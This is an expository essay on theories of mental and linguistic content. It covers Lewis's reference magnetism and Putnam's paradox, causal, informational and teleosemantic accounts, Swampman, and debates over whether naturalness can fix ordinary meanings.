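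If a theory is consistent and the world contains enough objects, some assignment of referents makes all its sentences true, so under global descriptivism the theory could hardly be false. Lewis inferred that global descriptivism is at most part of the truth about reference. *A Note on Global Descriptivism and Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument* disputes this, arguing that on its only reasonable reading, global descriptivism does not guarantee that an ideal theory is true.

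Lewis added a second requirement, which philosophers now call reference magnetism. The correct interpretation must strike the best balance between making total theory true and assigning natural referents. He took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist himself. In the permuted interpretation of the sentences about Hazel, Rex and the oak, "is an animal" was true of a dog and a tree, and "chases" stood for a relation that is hard to describe without mentioning the permutation. The ordinary interpretation strikes the better balance because it makes the same sentences true with more natural referents.

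Sometimes the two requirements conflict. Suppose that people accept the sentence "All emeralds are green". Miners find some emeralds before 2100, all of them green, and nobody ever examines the rest, which are blue. If "green" meant grue, the sentence would be true, since the unexamined emeralds are blue. If it means green, the sentence is false, although nobody will ever have evidence against it. The first requirement therefore favours grue, but green can still win under the second because it is much more natural and makes little of the theory false. Even an ideal theory may then contain a false sentence, which Putnam had denied.

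Naturalness cannot be the only consideration either. If it were, "cat" might refer to things with electric charge, but then most of what people say about cats would be false. Lewis said the correct interpretation is the one that best balances naturalness against fit with what people say. He thought this trade-off was vague and would leave some indeterminacy. In a footnote, he doubted that rabbit stages were much less eligible than rabbits.

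### "Just more theory"

Putnam replied that any proposed constraint is just more theory. Suppose we add to our total theory the sentence "Our words refer to natural things". The permutation also gives new referents to "refer" and "natural", and the sentence is as true on the permuted interpretation as on the ordinary one.

Lewis answered that an interpretation satisfies the constraint only if the referents it assigns are natural. Making a sentence about the constraint true is not enough. The permuted interpretation makes "Our words refer to natural things" true only by changing what "natural" means. It still assigns unnatural referents, so it fails the constraint. The constraint applied to people's words long before anyone thought of it, and it would still apply if everyone rejected it.

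Lewis considered two reasons why this answer might seem to cheat. One is that Putnam can always ask what the words in the answer refer to, and a defender who cites the constraint again seems to beg the question. Lewis granted that the defender cannot win under these rules, but pointed out that the defender's account may still be true, and its words may have definite referents because of the constraint they describe.

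The other reason is the thought that a constraint on reference could be binding only because we decided to speak a language that works that way. Any such decision would be something we say or think, and so would be more theory. Lewis concluded from the paradox that this picture is wrong, and that we do not decide what settles reference, just as we do not decide everything our words refer to.

This defends the possibility of a constraint that does not depend on our accepting it, and it works equally well for other constraints of this type. A causal theorist can say that words refer to what causes people to use them, whatever anyone believes about causes. A defender of phenomenal determinacy can say that the experience itself, rather than our descriptions of it, fixes the content.

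### The dispute over what Lewis believed

Most readers took *Putnam's Paradox* to state Lewis's own theory of meaning. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls this the orthodox reading. On this reading, roughly, a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with how people use it. Weatherson finds it in works by Ted Sider, Stalnaker, Williams and himself. Stalnaker treats global descriptivism as Lewis's most detailed answer to the problem of how anything, including thought, has content.

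Schwarz, in *Against magnetism* (2014), argued that there is no evidence that Lewis held this view of words. Elsewhere Lewis explained the meaning of sentences by convention. "It's raining" means that it is raining because people try to say it only when it is raining and expect others to do the same. These intentions and expectations do not include a preference for natural referents. Schwarz also argued in a 2006 draft that reference magnetism could give words secret meanings. Someone might introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness constrained words directly, "poiu" might really mean only members of the administration, without any of its users knowing.

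Schwarz also cites Lewis's own remarks. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis said it would be better to start with beliefs and desires and go on to language. In *New Work*, he complained that Putnam had considered the language of the encyclopedia and forgotten the language of the pub. Schwarz concludes that Lewis was offering the best reply available to someone who shared Putnam's assumptions, though Lewis did not share them.

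Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, answered with evidence from Lewis's letters. In 1988 Lewis told Peter Forrest, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", and said that naturalness would exclude the worst interpretations and that fit, "something like making ideal theory come true", might decide among the others. In 2001 he wrote to Mary Kate McGowan that thought or language needs reference magnetism to have fairly determinate content. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride also see no conflict between this view and Lewis's earlier work. Conventions settle when whole sentences are true, and Lewis had admitted that this leaves the reference of individual words open. On their reading, he later used naturalness to settle it.

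In a 2019 blog post, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz replied that the letters show only that Lewis thought this a good answer to Putnam. In the letter to Forrest, Lewis then wondered how much further one could go while ignoring the difference between interpreting thought and interpreting language. Schwarz takes this as support for his interpretation, but does not discuss the words "My view". He thinks the best evidence against it is a footnote in Lewis's "Many, but Almost One" (1993), where Lewis wrote that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought". Schwarz said he was 80 to 90 per cent confident in his interpretation.

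In the comments below the post, Schwarz described a community that wrongly believes that all birds breathe fire. An interpreter could make this belief true by taking "breathe fire" to refer to breathing with air sacs, a fairly natural property that birds have. Yet by convention the community uses "All birds breathe fire" to say that all birds breathe fire. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride had already answered a more abstract version of this objection by saying that the convention comes first, and that naturalness only determines which of the referents compatible with the convention is the right one. This avoids the absurd result, but it gives naturalness a smaller role than it has in *Putnam's Paradox*, where it helps to determine which sentences are true. The letters make it hard to believe that Lewis gave naturalness no direct role in reference, but they do not show that he replaced his account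 of convention with global descriptivism.

### Why thought has to come first

Both sides agree that Lewis explained language by way of thought and that he used naturalness to constrain what people think. This constraint on thought is the important one for the argument from consciousness. If naturalness affected only words, a defender of phenomenal determinacy could accept that it helps to make "rabbit" refer to rabbits, and still hold that the walker's silent thought about a rabbit has definite content only because of what it is like to think it. And if words get their meaning from speakers' beliefs and intentions, as they do on Lewis's account, the definite meanings of words would depend on the definite content of thoughts, and so on consciousness.

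Reference magnetism would apply directly to thought if people thought in a mental language whose words needed referents, but Lewis did not assume that they do. He assigned content to whole states, including perceptual experiences, according to their causes and effects. A state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things typically cause it. If this is right, experience gets its content from causal roles and the naturalness of properties. The second premise of the argument for phenomenal determinacy would then be false, provided that these facts are enough to select the ordinary contents and that a system without experience could have states with the right roles.

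However, the constraint on thought does not by itself answer Quine. As Schwarz observes, Lewis's argument about swapped worlds reassigns whole beliefs and desires, not the reference of their parts. Mary's two interpretations differ over what the world is like, since soup that stays soup and soup that becomes a kangaroo belong to different possible worlds. But if rabbits and rabbit stages necessarily occur together, there is a rabbit nearby in exactly the worlds where there is a rabbit stage nearby. For Lewis a property is a class of possible things, so being near a rabbit and being near a rabbit stage are then the same property, and naturalness cannot favour one over the other as the content of the walker's belief. To separate them, a theory has to identify parts within the thought, such as a concept of a rabbit, and specify what those parts refer to.

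## Theories that derive content from causes, information and biological function

Causal theorists usually begin with the parts of a thought. They assume that people think in mental symbols, which are patterns of brain activity, and look for what connects each symbol to the thing it stands for. Philosophers often write these symbols in capitals, so COW is the symbol a person uses to think about cows.

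The idea has everyday precedents. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, because each year of growth usually produces a ring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, current interest in causal theories owes much to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

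### A horse on a dark night

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the simplest view of this kind the "crude causal theory". It holds that a mental symbol represents whatever reliably causes it. For example, COW represents cows because cows reliably cause people to think COW. The theory explains content without mentioning experience or anyone's intentions.

Now suppose the walker passes a field on a dark night, sees a horse and mistakenly thinks there is a cow there. The horse caused COW, as horses on dark nights regularly do, so on the crude theory COW represents anything that is either a cow or a horse on a dark night. The animal in the field is one of these, so the walker's thought is true. The theory makes every other mistaken thought true in the same way, because whatever causes the mistake becomes part of what the symbol represents. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the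 theory gives COW a meaning joined by "or".

Cummins points out in *Covariance II* that any cause becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, so we can't exclude horses from the content of COW just because they seldom cause it. People also make some mistakes systematically, such as always taking shrews for mice. Kripke's objection about the man who forgets to carry had the same form.

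A symbol can also be caused by something it does not represent when nobody has made a mistake. Boghossian notes in *Naturalizing Content* that musing about horses may lead a person to muse about cows. The thought about horses then causes COW, but COW does not represent thoughts about horses.

Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. If these include good light and a short distance, they exclude the horse on a dark night but not the thought about horses, because one thought can lead to another under normal conditions. Fodor also asked why COW should keep its daytime meaning after dark. A theorist could just as well hold that it means *cow* in good light and *cow or horse* in bad light.

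### Dretske on information

Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information, which he took to have existed in the world long before there were any minds to interpret it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the definition at the centre of his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

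Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second condition ensures that the reading adds something to what the driver already knew.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. Suppose that 0.9 were enough. A signal might make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a cow and 0.91 probable that it is lame. If these are independent, the probability that it is a lame cow is only about 0.83, so the signal would carry both pieces of information separately but not together. Information could also get lost in a chain of signals even if every link passed it on, because the small chances of error would add up. And someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not have the information that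 it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought Dretske was wrong to require a probability of 1, but did not think the mistake ruined the general plan. An obvious worry is that nothing ever meets the requirement, since a gauge, for example, might be broken. Dretske replied that we work out what an instrument shows by holding certain background conditions fixed, such as the state of its springs. He admitted that deciding what to hold fixed has a "certain arbitrary or pragmatic element", and argued that our concept of knowledge contains the same element. The admission is awkward for anyone who wants information to fix content without an interpreter.

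The probabilities must also reflect laws. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in but not about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading does not depend on the other room. Similarly, if all the spheres nearby are plastic only by accident, a signal can carry the information that a ball is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. But when nothing can be *F* without being *G*, a signal that carries the information that something is *F* also carries the information that it is *G*, so information alone cannot distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages.

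Information in this sense is never false. If there is no cow in the field, nothing carries the information that there is one. Dretske therefore had to add something to explain false belief, and he did so by comparing the brain to a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at that spot, even if the mapmaker has put the lake in the wrong valley, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. Brain states get their meaning through learning. A child sees birds and other animals, and adults correct the child's mistakes until something in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If an airplane later produces the same response, the child falsely believes that it is a bird.

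Dretske also used learning to exclude some unwanted contents. Every signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms. But a child who has learned the concept of water does not respond to rust or air, which contain oxygen too. The child has become sensitive to the properties that indicate water, so those properties determine the concept.

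Fodor objected that the training does not exclude the horse from the content of COW. If a horse had appeared in the dark just before the child's last lesson, it would have caused COW then too. The child may therefore have learned a symbol for cows and for horses on dark nights, and be applying it correctly. Appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the child about cows would explain one content by means of another. Fodor also doubted that there is any principled point at which learning stops and mistakes begin.

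### Fodor on asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution dispenses with special conditions and periods of training. He observed that horses cause COW only because people take them for cows, whereas cows do not need any help from horses. On his theory, COW means *cow* if:

1. it is a law that cows cause COW;
2. anything else that causes COW does so only because cows cause COW, and not the other way round;
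3. this dependence holds now, whatever the order in which the thinker learned things.

For the horse on a dark night, the second condition comes to a pair of counterfactuals:

- If cows did not cause COW, horses on dark nights would not cause COW. This has to be true.
- If horses on dark nights did not cause COW, cows would not cause COW. This has to be false.

Both claims look right. Someone who did not respond to cows with COW would have no reason to respond that way to an animal that resembles one. But someone who learned to tell horses from cows in the dark would still recognise cows. The theory also covers cases where one thought prompts another. A thought about horses can prompt COW only because COW is already connected with cows. The third condition allows for a person who came to recognise cows only by first looking at horses. The link with cows would have depended on the link with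 horses, yet COW could still mean *cow*.

Cummins objects that the counterfactuals come out right only if we imagine different things going wrong in each. His own example uses mice and shrews, but the argument is the same for cows and horses. Both cause COW by having a cow-like look, so three links might break.

| What changes | Do cows still cause COW? | Do horses on dark nights still cause COW? |
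|---|---|---|
| The cow-like look no longer causes COW | No | No |
| Cows no longer have the look | No | Yes |
| Horses on dark nights no longer have the look | Yes | No |

To make the first counterfactual true, we have to imagine that the look no longer causes COW. If we imagine instead that cows lose the look, perhaps through a disfiguring disease, horses still cause COW even though cows no longer do. To make the second counterfactual false, we have to imagine that horses lose the look. Cummins concedes that a defender could specify how to evaluate each counterfactual, but doubts that the result would still explain why COW means *cow*.

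Fodor also had a version that compares possible situations. It requires a possible situation in which only cows cause COW, and this situation must be closer to the actual one than any in which other things cause COW and cows do not. This avoids evaluating the two counterfactuals by different rules. Boghossian replies that the appeal to normal conditions also needed a situation in which only cows cause COW, so Fodor's version inherits the same difficulties.

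It is also unclear why the dependence should hold at all. COW is a pattern of activity in the brain, and a well-placed electrode could presumably produce it whether or not cows could. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa concluded that Fodor's second condition is rarely or never satisfied. The natural explanation for why horses could produce this activity only because cows can is that COW means *cow* and people mistake horses for cows. But this explanation relies on the very meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same threat to causal theories in general, since attempts to pick out the right causes tend to rely on facts about meaning.

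### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and reproduce. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect for which natural selection favoured hearts in the past. The noise is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did, not on what it can do now. That is why we can call it a failing heart and not just a lump of muscle that does something else. A trait can even fail to perform its function most of the time. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them die without doing so.

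Teleosemantics derives content from functions of this kind. It allows for error because a state can have a function connected with cows even when something else causes it. If COW has the function of guiding behaviour towards cows, it misrepresents when a horse causes it. This account of error does not require that horses cause COW rarely or only in abnormal conditions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses that the standard involved is descriptive. The claim that a heart is supposed to pump describes its history, and no "ought" follows from it. This will not satisfy anyone who shares Kripke's view that meaning creates genuine obligations. But the standard does separate correct from incorrect uses, and Ruth Millikan has used it to answer Kripke's sceptic.

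### The monkeys that call and the monkeys that listen

In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) introduces the theory with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in Kenya. The monkeys have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other monkeys that hear them respectively run into the trees, look up or look down. The caller is the producer of the signal and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. The same division can exist inside one animal, where the visual system produces a state and the system that controls movement consumes it.

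Suppose that fast-moving clouds and low-flying aircraft often cause the eagle call. If the call's meaning depends only on what causes it, the disjunction problem returns, and the call seems to mean *eagle, cloud or aircraft*. Papineau instead considers how the call's consumers respond to it. Looking up has helped vervets survive when an eagle was overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle, even if most calls are false alarms.

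Millikan, who developed the distinction between producers and consumers of signals in 1984, holds that selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. Consumers' responses to a kind of signal have sometimes helped to preserve or spread that kind of consumer. A signal of that kind represents what such signals had to correspond to for this to happen in the usual way. The correspondence follows a rule that covers a whole family of signals. In a honeybee's dance, for example, the direction and length of one part correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so the rule determines where the nectar should be even if no bee has performed that dance before. Millikan denies that consumers alone fix content, although many readers attribute this view to her, and her later work pays more attention to the information that producers supply.

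Papineau states the consumer-based theory as a formula. Suppose a state *R* makes a consumer behave in way *B*, and the consumer's function is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* will achieve *E*.

In creatures with desires, the desires supply the ends. On Papineau's account, a desire for food is a desire whose function is to get one food. If this desire and a certain belief lead a person to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because going there will satisfy the desire if there is. But the person acts on many beliefs at once, including some about where the fridge is. Papineau proposes finding the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, then comparing sets that share a member. Even when all the beliefs are true, success depends on background conditions such as gravity, about which the person may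 have no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the account needs further changes but that it is unclear which ones.

Critics of teleosemantics also object that natural selection favours useful behaviour whether or not the representations behind it are true. Papineau answers that false alarms do not help the monkeys. The eagle call benefits them only when it is true, and that benefit outweighs the drawback of many needless glances at the sky. A harder case is that people may benefit from overestimating their social standing, because it makes them enterprising. Papineau replies that such a belief has two functions. It keeps up the person's confidence, which it can do when false, and it guides action. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win the prize money needs the belief to be true.

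Dretske and Karen Neander focus on the systems that produce representations. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Neander's theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out from work published between 2013 and 2017, is based on a system's functions of responding to things. If selection favoured a visual system because red things caused it to go into a state, RED, the system has the function of going into RED in response to red things, and RED represents that something red is present. If something else causes RED, as may happen in an illusion of colour contrast, the state misrepresents.

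Neander adds that selection can only have favoured sensitivities that a system had, so a state in the visual system can represent only what can affect that system. In a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski, predators called snorf hunt creatures called kimu in the valleys at dawn. A mutation lets some kimu detect red and inclines them to approach it. These kimu climb the hills each morning to see the sunrise, and so escape the snorf and have more offspring, although they may never have seen a snorf. The new state represents red on Neander's theory, but on Millikan's it represents the absence of snorf, because climbing towards the red helped the kimu only if there were no snorf there.

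Pietroski thought the state clearly represents red, since the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Papineau replies that this reads more into the story than it contains. If the state also helped the kimu to find apples and avoid blood, a consumer-based theory could allow that it represented red. But if it only ever takes them away from danger, there is nothing strange about saying that it represents safety. Philosophers disagree in the same way about whether a frog's signal for prey represents food or something small, dark and moving. They also disagree about why it does not represent light on the retina.

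Neander's theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. As it stands, it could not cover every concept, because some concepts, such as TOMORROW, stand for things that cannot cause them. Consumer-based theories have a different difficulty with human concepts, since no gene has spread because it made people think about toothpicks. Papineau suggests that learning can play the part of natural selection by preserving ways of thinking that have worked well for an individual. Children also learn ways of thinking from their parents, and some of these may have spread because they helped the people who had them. Once simple concepts have functions, people can combine them in new thoughts, much as bees can perform new dances. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks. This outlines how TABLE might acquire a function, but it does not show that the function would pick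 out only tables.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) presents "varitel semantics", a theory that allows content to depend on several kinds of relation. It applies to systems that produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this requirement, but one that also responds to changes in light barely does. Something must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival. The system must also produce the outcome by using relations between its inner parts and the world. The parts may carry information about their surroundings, or the relations among them may mirror relations among outside things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

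Shea does not need to divide a system into producers and consumers, which is an advantage with brains, whose parts are highly interconnected. Some critics think his requirements let in too many systems. His way of determining content is close to Millikan's and Papineau's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether it shares their problem of content that is too specific. An ancestral frog, for instance, gained nothing from catching an infected fly, so perhaps its signal meant *food that is not infected*. Millikan answers that the frog's visual system received no information about infection, so it could not have had the function of producing signals that matched whether a fly was infected.

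### Swampman

If selected functions fix content, a creature with no history has no thoughts. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical replica of himself that came into existence in a swamp by chance. Davidson's friends would notice no difference between the two. But neither selection nor learning has shaped anything in Swampman, so on standard versions of teleosemantics his inner states have no functions and represent nothing. Most people find this very hard to believe. The case is not an objection to Fodor's theory, in which content depends on present laws and not on the past.

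Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman would have no thoughts and argue that intuition is a poor guide here. In 1700 people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but nothing could have been water without being H₂O. Likewise, we can imagine that Swampman has beliefs, but if having beliefs consists partly in having the right history, he could not have any.

Papineau does not dispute the intuition that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what constitutes representation in the actual world, where every creature that represents anything has a history of selection, so a merely imaginary creature is no evidence against it. He admits that if a Swampman really existed, teleosemantics would be false. Peter Schulte has objected that even the possibility of a Swampman with thoughts is incompatible with the aim of reducing content to selected functions. The objection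 has some force, because if Swampman could think about rabbits without a history of selection, something other than selection would be enough to give his thoughts their content, and we would want to know why it was not enough for ours.

Other philosophers also tie content to function but don't make function depend on history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's heart and brain could have functions from the start. This account has attracted heavy criticism.

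Consciousness makes the case especially awkward for teleosemantics. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman would have experiences as soon as he came into existence. If he had a sensation of red, it would presumably seem to him that something was red, and this looks like a state with content. A defender of phenomenal determinacy can accept this result, but a defender of teleosemantics has to reject it. Dretske denied that experience depends only on a creature's present physical state. Neander and Papineau hold that a creature could be conscious without representing anything.

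### Content with or without experience

These theories all derive content from facts that scientists can investigate, such as which things cause a state, what it makes an animal do, and why earlier animals with such states survived. None of these facts includes what it is like to be in the state. If vervets turned out to have no experiences, biologists could still explain the eagle call and the brain states behind it in the same way, and on Papineau's theory both would still represent eagles.

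Papineau accepts that conscious states represent things but denies that they do so because they are conscious, since states with the same felt character could have represented something else or nothing. This contradicts the third premise of the argument for phenomenal determinacy, that an experience of thinking about rabbits could not have had any other content. He argues for this denial elsewhere and here offers teleosemantics as the alternative.

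According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horgan and Tienson's view that felt character alone fixes some content also gives them an argument against causal theories. They hold that felt character depends only on what is inside the subject, so the content it fixes cannot depend on causal links with the outside world. Dretske and Michael Tye deny that felt character is purely internal. They think that what an experience is like derives from what it represents, which depends partly on the subject's surroundings. On their view, experience cannot be the original source of content, because it needs content to have its character.

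A causal theorist can also reply without committing to a theory of consciousness. Stampe, Dretske and Fodor proposed sufficient conditions for a state to have content, and did not claim that all content must arise in this way. Even if Horgan and Tienson are right that some content comes from experience, a state that met such conditions could have determinate content without experience. But the conditions would have to yield the ordinary contents of our concepts, and all of them still have trouble distinguishing rabbits from rabbit stages.

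## Whether naturalness can select the ordinary contents

On Lewis's measure, a property is less natural the longer its definition in microphysical terms, so soup and rabbits both score badly. A definition of soup in terms of mass, charge and the properties of quarks would have to cover every recipe, and a definition of rabbits would have to cover every arrangement of particles that could make up a rabbit.

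However, Lewis needs only to compare the naturalness of rival contents. Defining soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is observing it apparently requires defining soup, and then kangaroos and observation as well. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, makes a similar point about permuted interpretations. If the shortest definition of an ordinary property has *n* symbols, the obvious definition of its permuted counterpart adds the permutation, and so has at least *n* + 1. But Lewis's theory does not rule out a shorter definition of the counterpart. The argument leaves Putnam with no reason to think that a permuted interpretation is as natural as the ordinary one, but it does not prove that the ordinary one is more natural.

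The comparison also requires finite definitions. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes or string would be. If soup and kangaroo soup both lack a finite definition, counting symbols cannot favour either. Williams considers three ways to repair the theory.

### Three repairs and their costs

The most direct repair is to find perfectly natural properties at larger scales. Biology, geology and ecology seem to have their own laws, causes and genuine similarities, so the property of being a rabbit might be perfectly natural, or nearly so. Williams calls this view macronaturalism.

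If biology supplies perfectly natural properties, however, psychology might supply some too, and belief, desire or even reference could be among them. A theory that treats reference as basic does not explain it. A defender who stops at biology still has to define soup, spoons and most everyday verbs in the vocabulary of the sciences. Perfectly natural biological properties also raise metaphysical problems. Followers of Lewis tend to expect perfectly natural properties to vary independently of one another, which suggests that something could be a physical duplicate of a rabbit without being a rabbit. And since species have vague boundaries, some of the world's basic properties would be vague. Williams objects to revising our whole picture of fundamental reality to solve a problem about representation, but acknowledges that this objection is weaker against anyone who already needs large-scale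 natural properties to explain causation and similarity.

Another option is to give up counting symbols and take it as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others. Green is then more natural than grue, whether or not anyone can define either from physics. The difficulty is that a theory of meaning has to rank whole interpretations, not single properties. Suppose that three interpretations, A, B and C, differ only over three words, and that their candidate meanings rank as follows:

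| Word | Most natural | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | A | B | C |
| "tree" | B | C | A |
| "human" | C | A | B |

A has a more natural candidate than B for two of the three words. B does better than C for two words, and C does better than A for two, so these rankings don't make any one interpretation the most eligible. If naturalness came in amounts, as length does, we could add them up, but then the defender would have to accept amounts of naturalness as basic too. Williams also reports that Hansen and Morreau have found that a version of Arrow's theorem, a result in economics about the limits on combining several rankings into one, causes trouble here.

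This problem is less serious for the most far-fetched rival interpretations. If the ordinary interpretation is more natural for some words and no less natural for any, every sensible method of combining the rankings will rank it higher. Comparative naturalness could therefore exclude kangaroo soup and many permutations, even if it cannot decide between some closer rivals. Its main weakness is that it does not explain the ranking itself.

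Williams's remaining suggestion still counts the length of definitions, but the definitions are in a language we already speak, such as English, instead of the language of physics. "Soup" and "rabbit" then have the shortest possible definitions. But suppose that French speakers use *vert* for a range of colours slightly bluer than green. English has a word for green but none for that range, so the theory would wrongly predict that *vert* means green. It would also do badly with creatures who live among things for which English has no words. And an interpreter could point to a sample of a permuted property and call the property "that", which would make it as eligible as any other.

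This repair is circular when applied to thought, because eligibility would depend on what our own concepts mean, which is what a theory of content has to explain. Williams notes that someone who thinks reference explains nothing might accept an arbitrary list of eligible properties. But a rival to phenomenal determinacy cannot rely on such a list, because it has to explain why the walker's thought is about rabbits.

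### An interpretation in arithmetic

Permuted interpretations start from the ordinary one and add something, which is why they seem bound to be less natural. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams describes a rival that does not start from the ordinary interpretation at all. It relies on a theorem that the logician Leon Henkin published in 1949, according to which every consistent theory in first-order logic has a model. Williams illustrates the proof with a theory that has only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog". The construction has four steps:

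1. Add a name for an example of each thing the theory says there is. "Fido" names a dog, and "Betsy" names something that is not a dog.
2. For every sentence that the theory leaves open, add either the sentence or its negation, keeping the theory consistent. This may require more names.
3. Use the names themselves as the objects. The name "Fido" refers to itself, and "dog" is true of it because the theory contains "Fido is a dog". If the theory identifies two named things, their names count as one object.
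4. Replace these objects with numbers, such as 0 for "Fido" and 1 for "Betsy".

"Dog" is now true of 0 and false of 1, so both original sentences are true. Williams applies the same method to our total theory, taken as everything people find too obvious to question. If this theory allows that there are only finitely many things, it has a model made up of finitely many numbers. An interpreter can specify each predicate by listing the numbers it is true of. "Is a rabbit" might be true of 4, 19 and 302. The complete list is enormous, but it contains some finite number *m* of logical connectives, such as "and" and "or".

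Imagine a world exactly like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, which may consist of still smaller ones. Each new layer makes the definition of a rabbit longer, because the perfectly natural properties are now at a lower level. The arithmetical list stays the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in our world the list needs a trillion connectives and the ordinary interpretation needs a hundred billion. If each new layer multiplies the second number by ten, then after two layers the ordinary interpretation needs ten trillion, and the arithmetical one is simpler.

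In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people would behave just as we do among objects that look and act exactly like ours, but all their words would refer to numbers. Williams finds this unbelievable. Nobody knows how long either specification is for our world, so Lewis's measure also gives us no reason to be confident that our word "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

Drobňák (2022), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, replies that Williams has shown only that the arithmetical interpretation's fit with total theory is independent of microphysics. Its degree of naturalness is not independent, because Lewis defined naturalness in terms of fundamental physical properties. If numbers can't be defined in physical terms, the arithmetical interpretation has no degree of naturalness and cannot compete. If it is defined in fundamental mathematical terms instead, comparing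 the length of its definition with the length of a physical one is like comparing one high jump in centimetres with another in inches. Drobňák concludes that all candidates must be definable in the same fundamental terms.

This reply proves too much, because people sometimes talk about numbers, and the ordinary interpretation of "seven" would then have no degree of naturalness either. It also depends on Williams's use of numbers, which is inessential to his example. Henkin's construction works with any objects, as long as there are enough of them, so an interpreter could replace the numbers with elementary particles and pick each one out by its physical relations to the others. The list would be longer, but it need not grow with each layer added to the world. Macronaturalism is a better defence, because if being a rabbit is itself perfectly natural, extra layers beneath the quarks do not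 change its definition.

Williams aimed the argument at global descriptivism, and it does not transfer easily to Lewis's account of thought, on which a person's beliefs have to make sense of her behaviour and fit what she perceives. If the walker stands still when she sees the grass move, the belief that there is a rabbit nearby helps to explain why in a way that a belief about the number 19 does not. Williams leaves open whether a similar argument works against Lewis's account of linguistic convention, which relies on beliefs that already have content.

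The argument does reach thought if we combine global descriptivism with a mental language, as Williams suggests one could. The total theory would be the set of mental sentences that a person steadily accepts, and the mental symbol RABBIT would refer to whatever it stands for on the most natural interpretation that makes those sentences true. Nothing in that theory excludes numbers as referents. A defender could add that rabbits cause people to think RABBIT and numbers do not, but then naturalness alone would no longer determine what RABBIT refers to.

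### The word "something"

Nearly all of Lewis's examples of natural and unnatural meanings are meanings of predicates, such as "green". Sud argues in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* that the meanings of logical words must also differ in naturalness.

Sud treats the meaning of "something" as a function from predicate meanings to propositions. Given the meaning of *is a rabbit*, for example, it returns the proposition that there is a rabbit. Suppose there is some proposition that our language cannot express. Then there is a predicate meaning that yields this proposition whatever object we apply it to, and no predicate of our language has that meaning. Sud gives "something" a twisted meaning that returns the proposition that monkeys fly when applied to this predicate meaning, and works normally in every other case. Since none of our predicates triggers the exception, every sentence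 keeps its ordinary truth conditions. Every predicate also keeps its ordinary meaning, so the naturalness of predicates gives us no reason to reject the twisted interpretation.

Sud doubts that we can dismiss indeterminacy in "something" on the grounds that the twisted meaning supports all the same inferences, while still insisting that predicates are determinate. Sud also gives a result that affects predicates. Suppose that unicorns are impossible, so that "unicorn" is true of nothing in any possible world. Sud reassigns the word to a perfectly natural property that no actual thing could have and that our language cannot describe. To compensate, "something", "not" and "or" take on twisted meanings that treat the new property as if nothing could have it. "There are unicorns" is still necessarily false, and every other sentence keeps its truth conditions. The new meaning of "unicorn" is at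 least as natural as the old one.

Both results rest on disputable assumptions. The first requires inexpressible propositions, which are harder to find if our variables range over properties as well as things. The second requires properties that belong only to kinds of thing the actual world lacks, and Sud supports this assumption by claiming that a quark could not have been anything else. Sud replies that reference should not depend on such obscure metaphysical questions, and that the results need only hold for some possible community of speakers.

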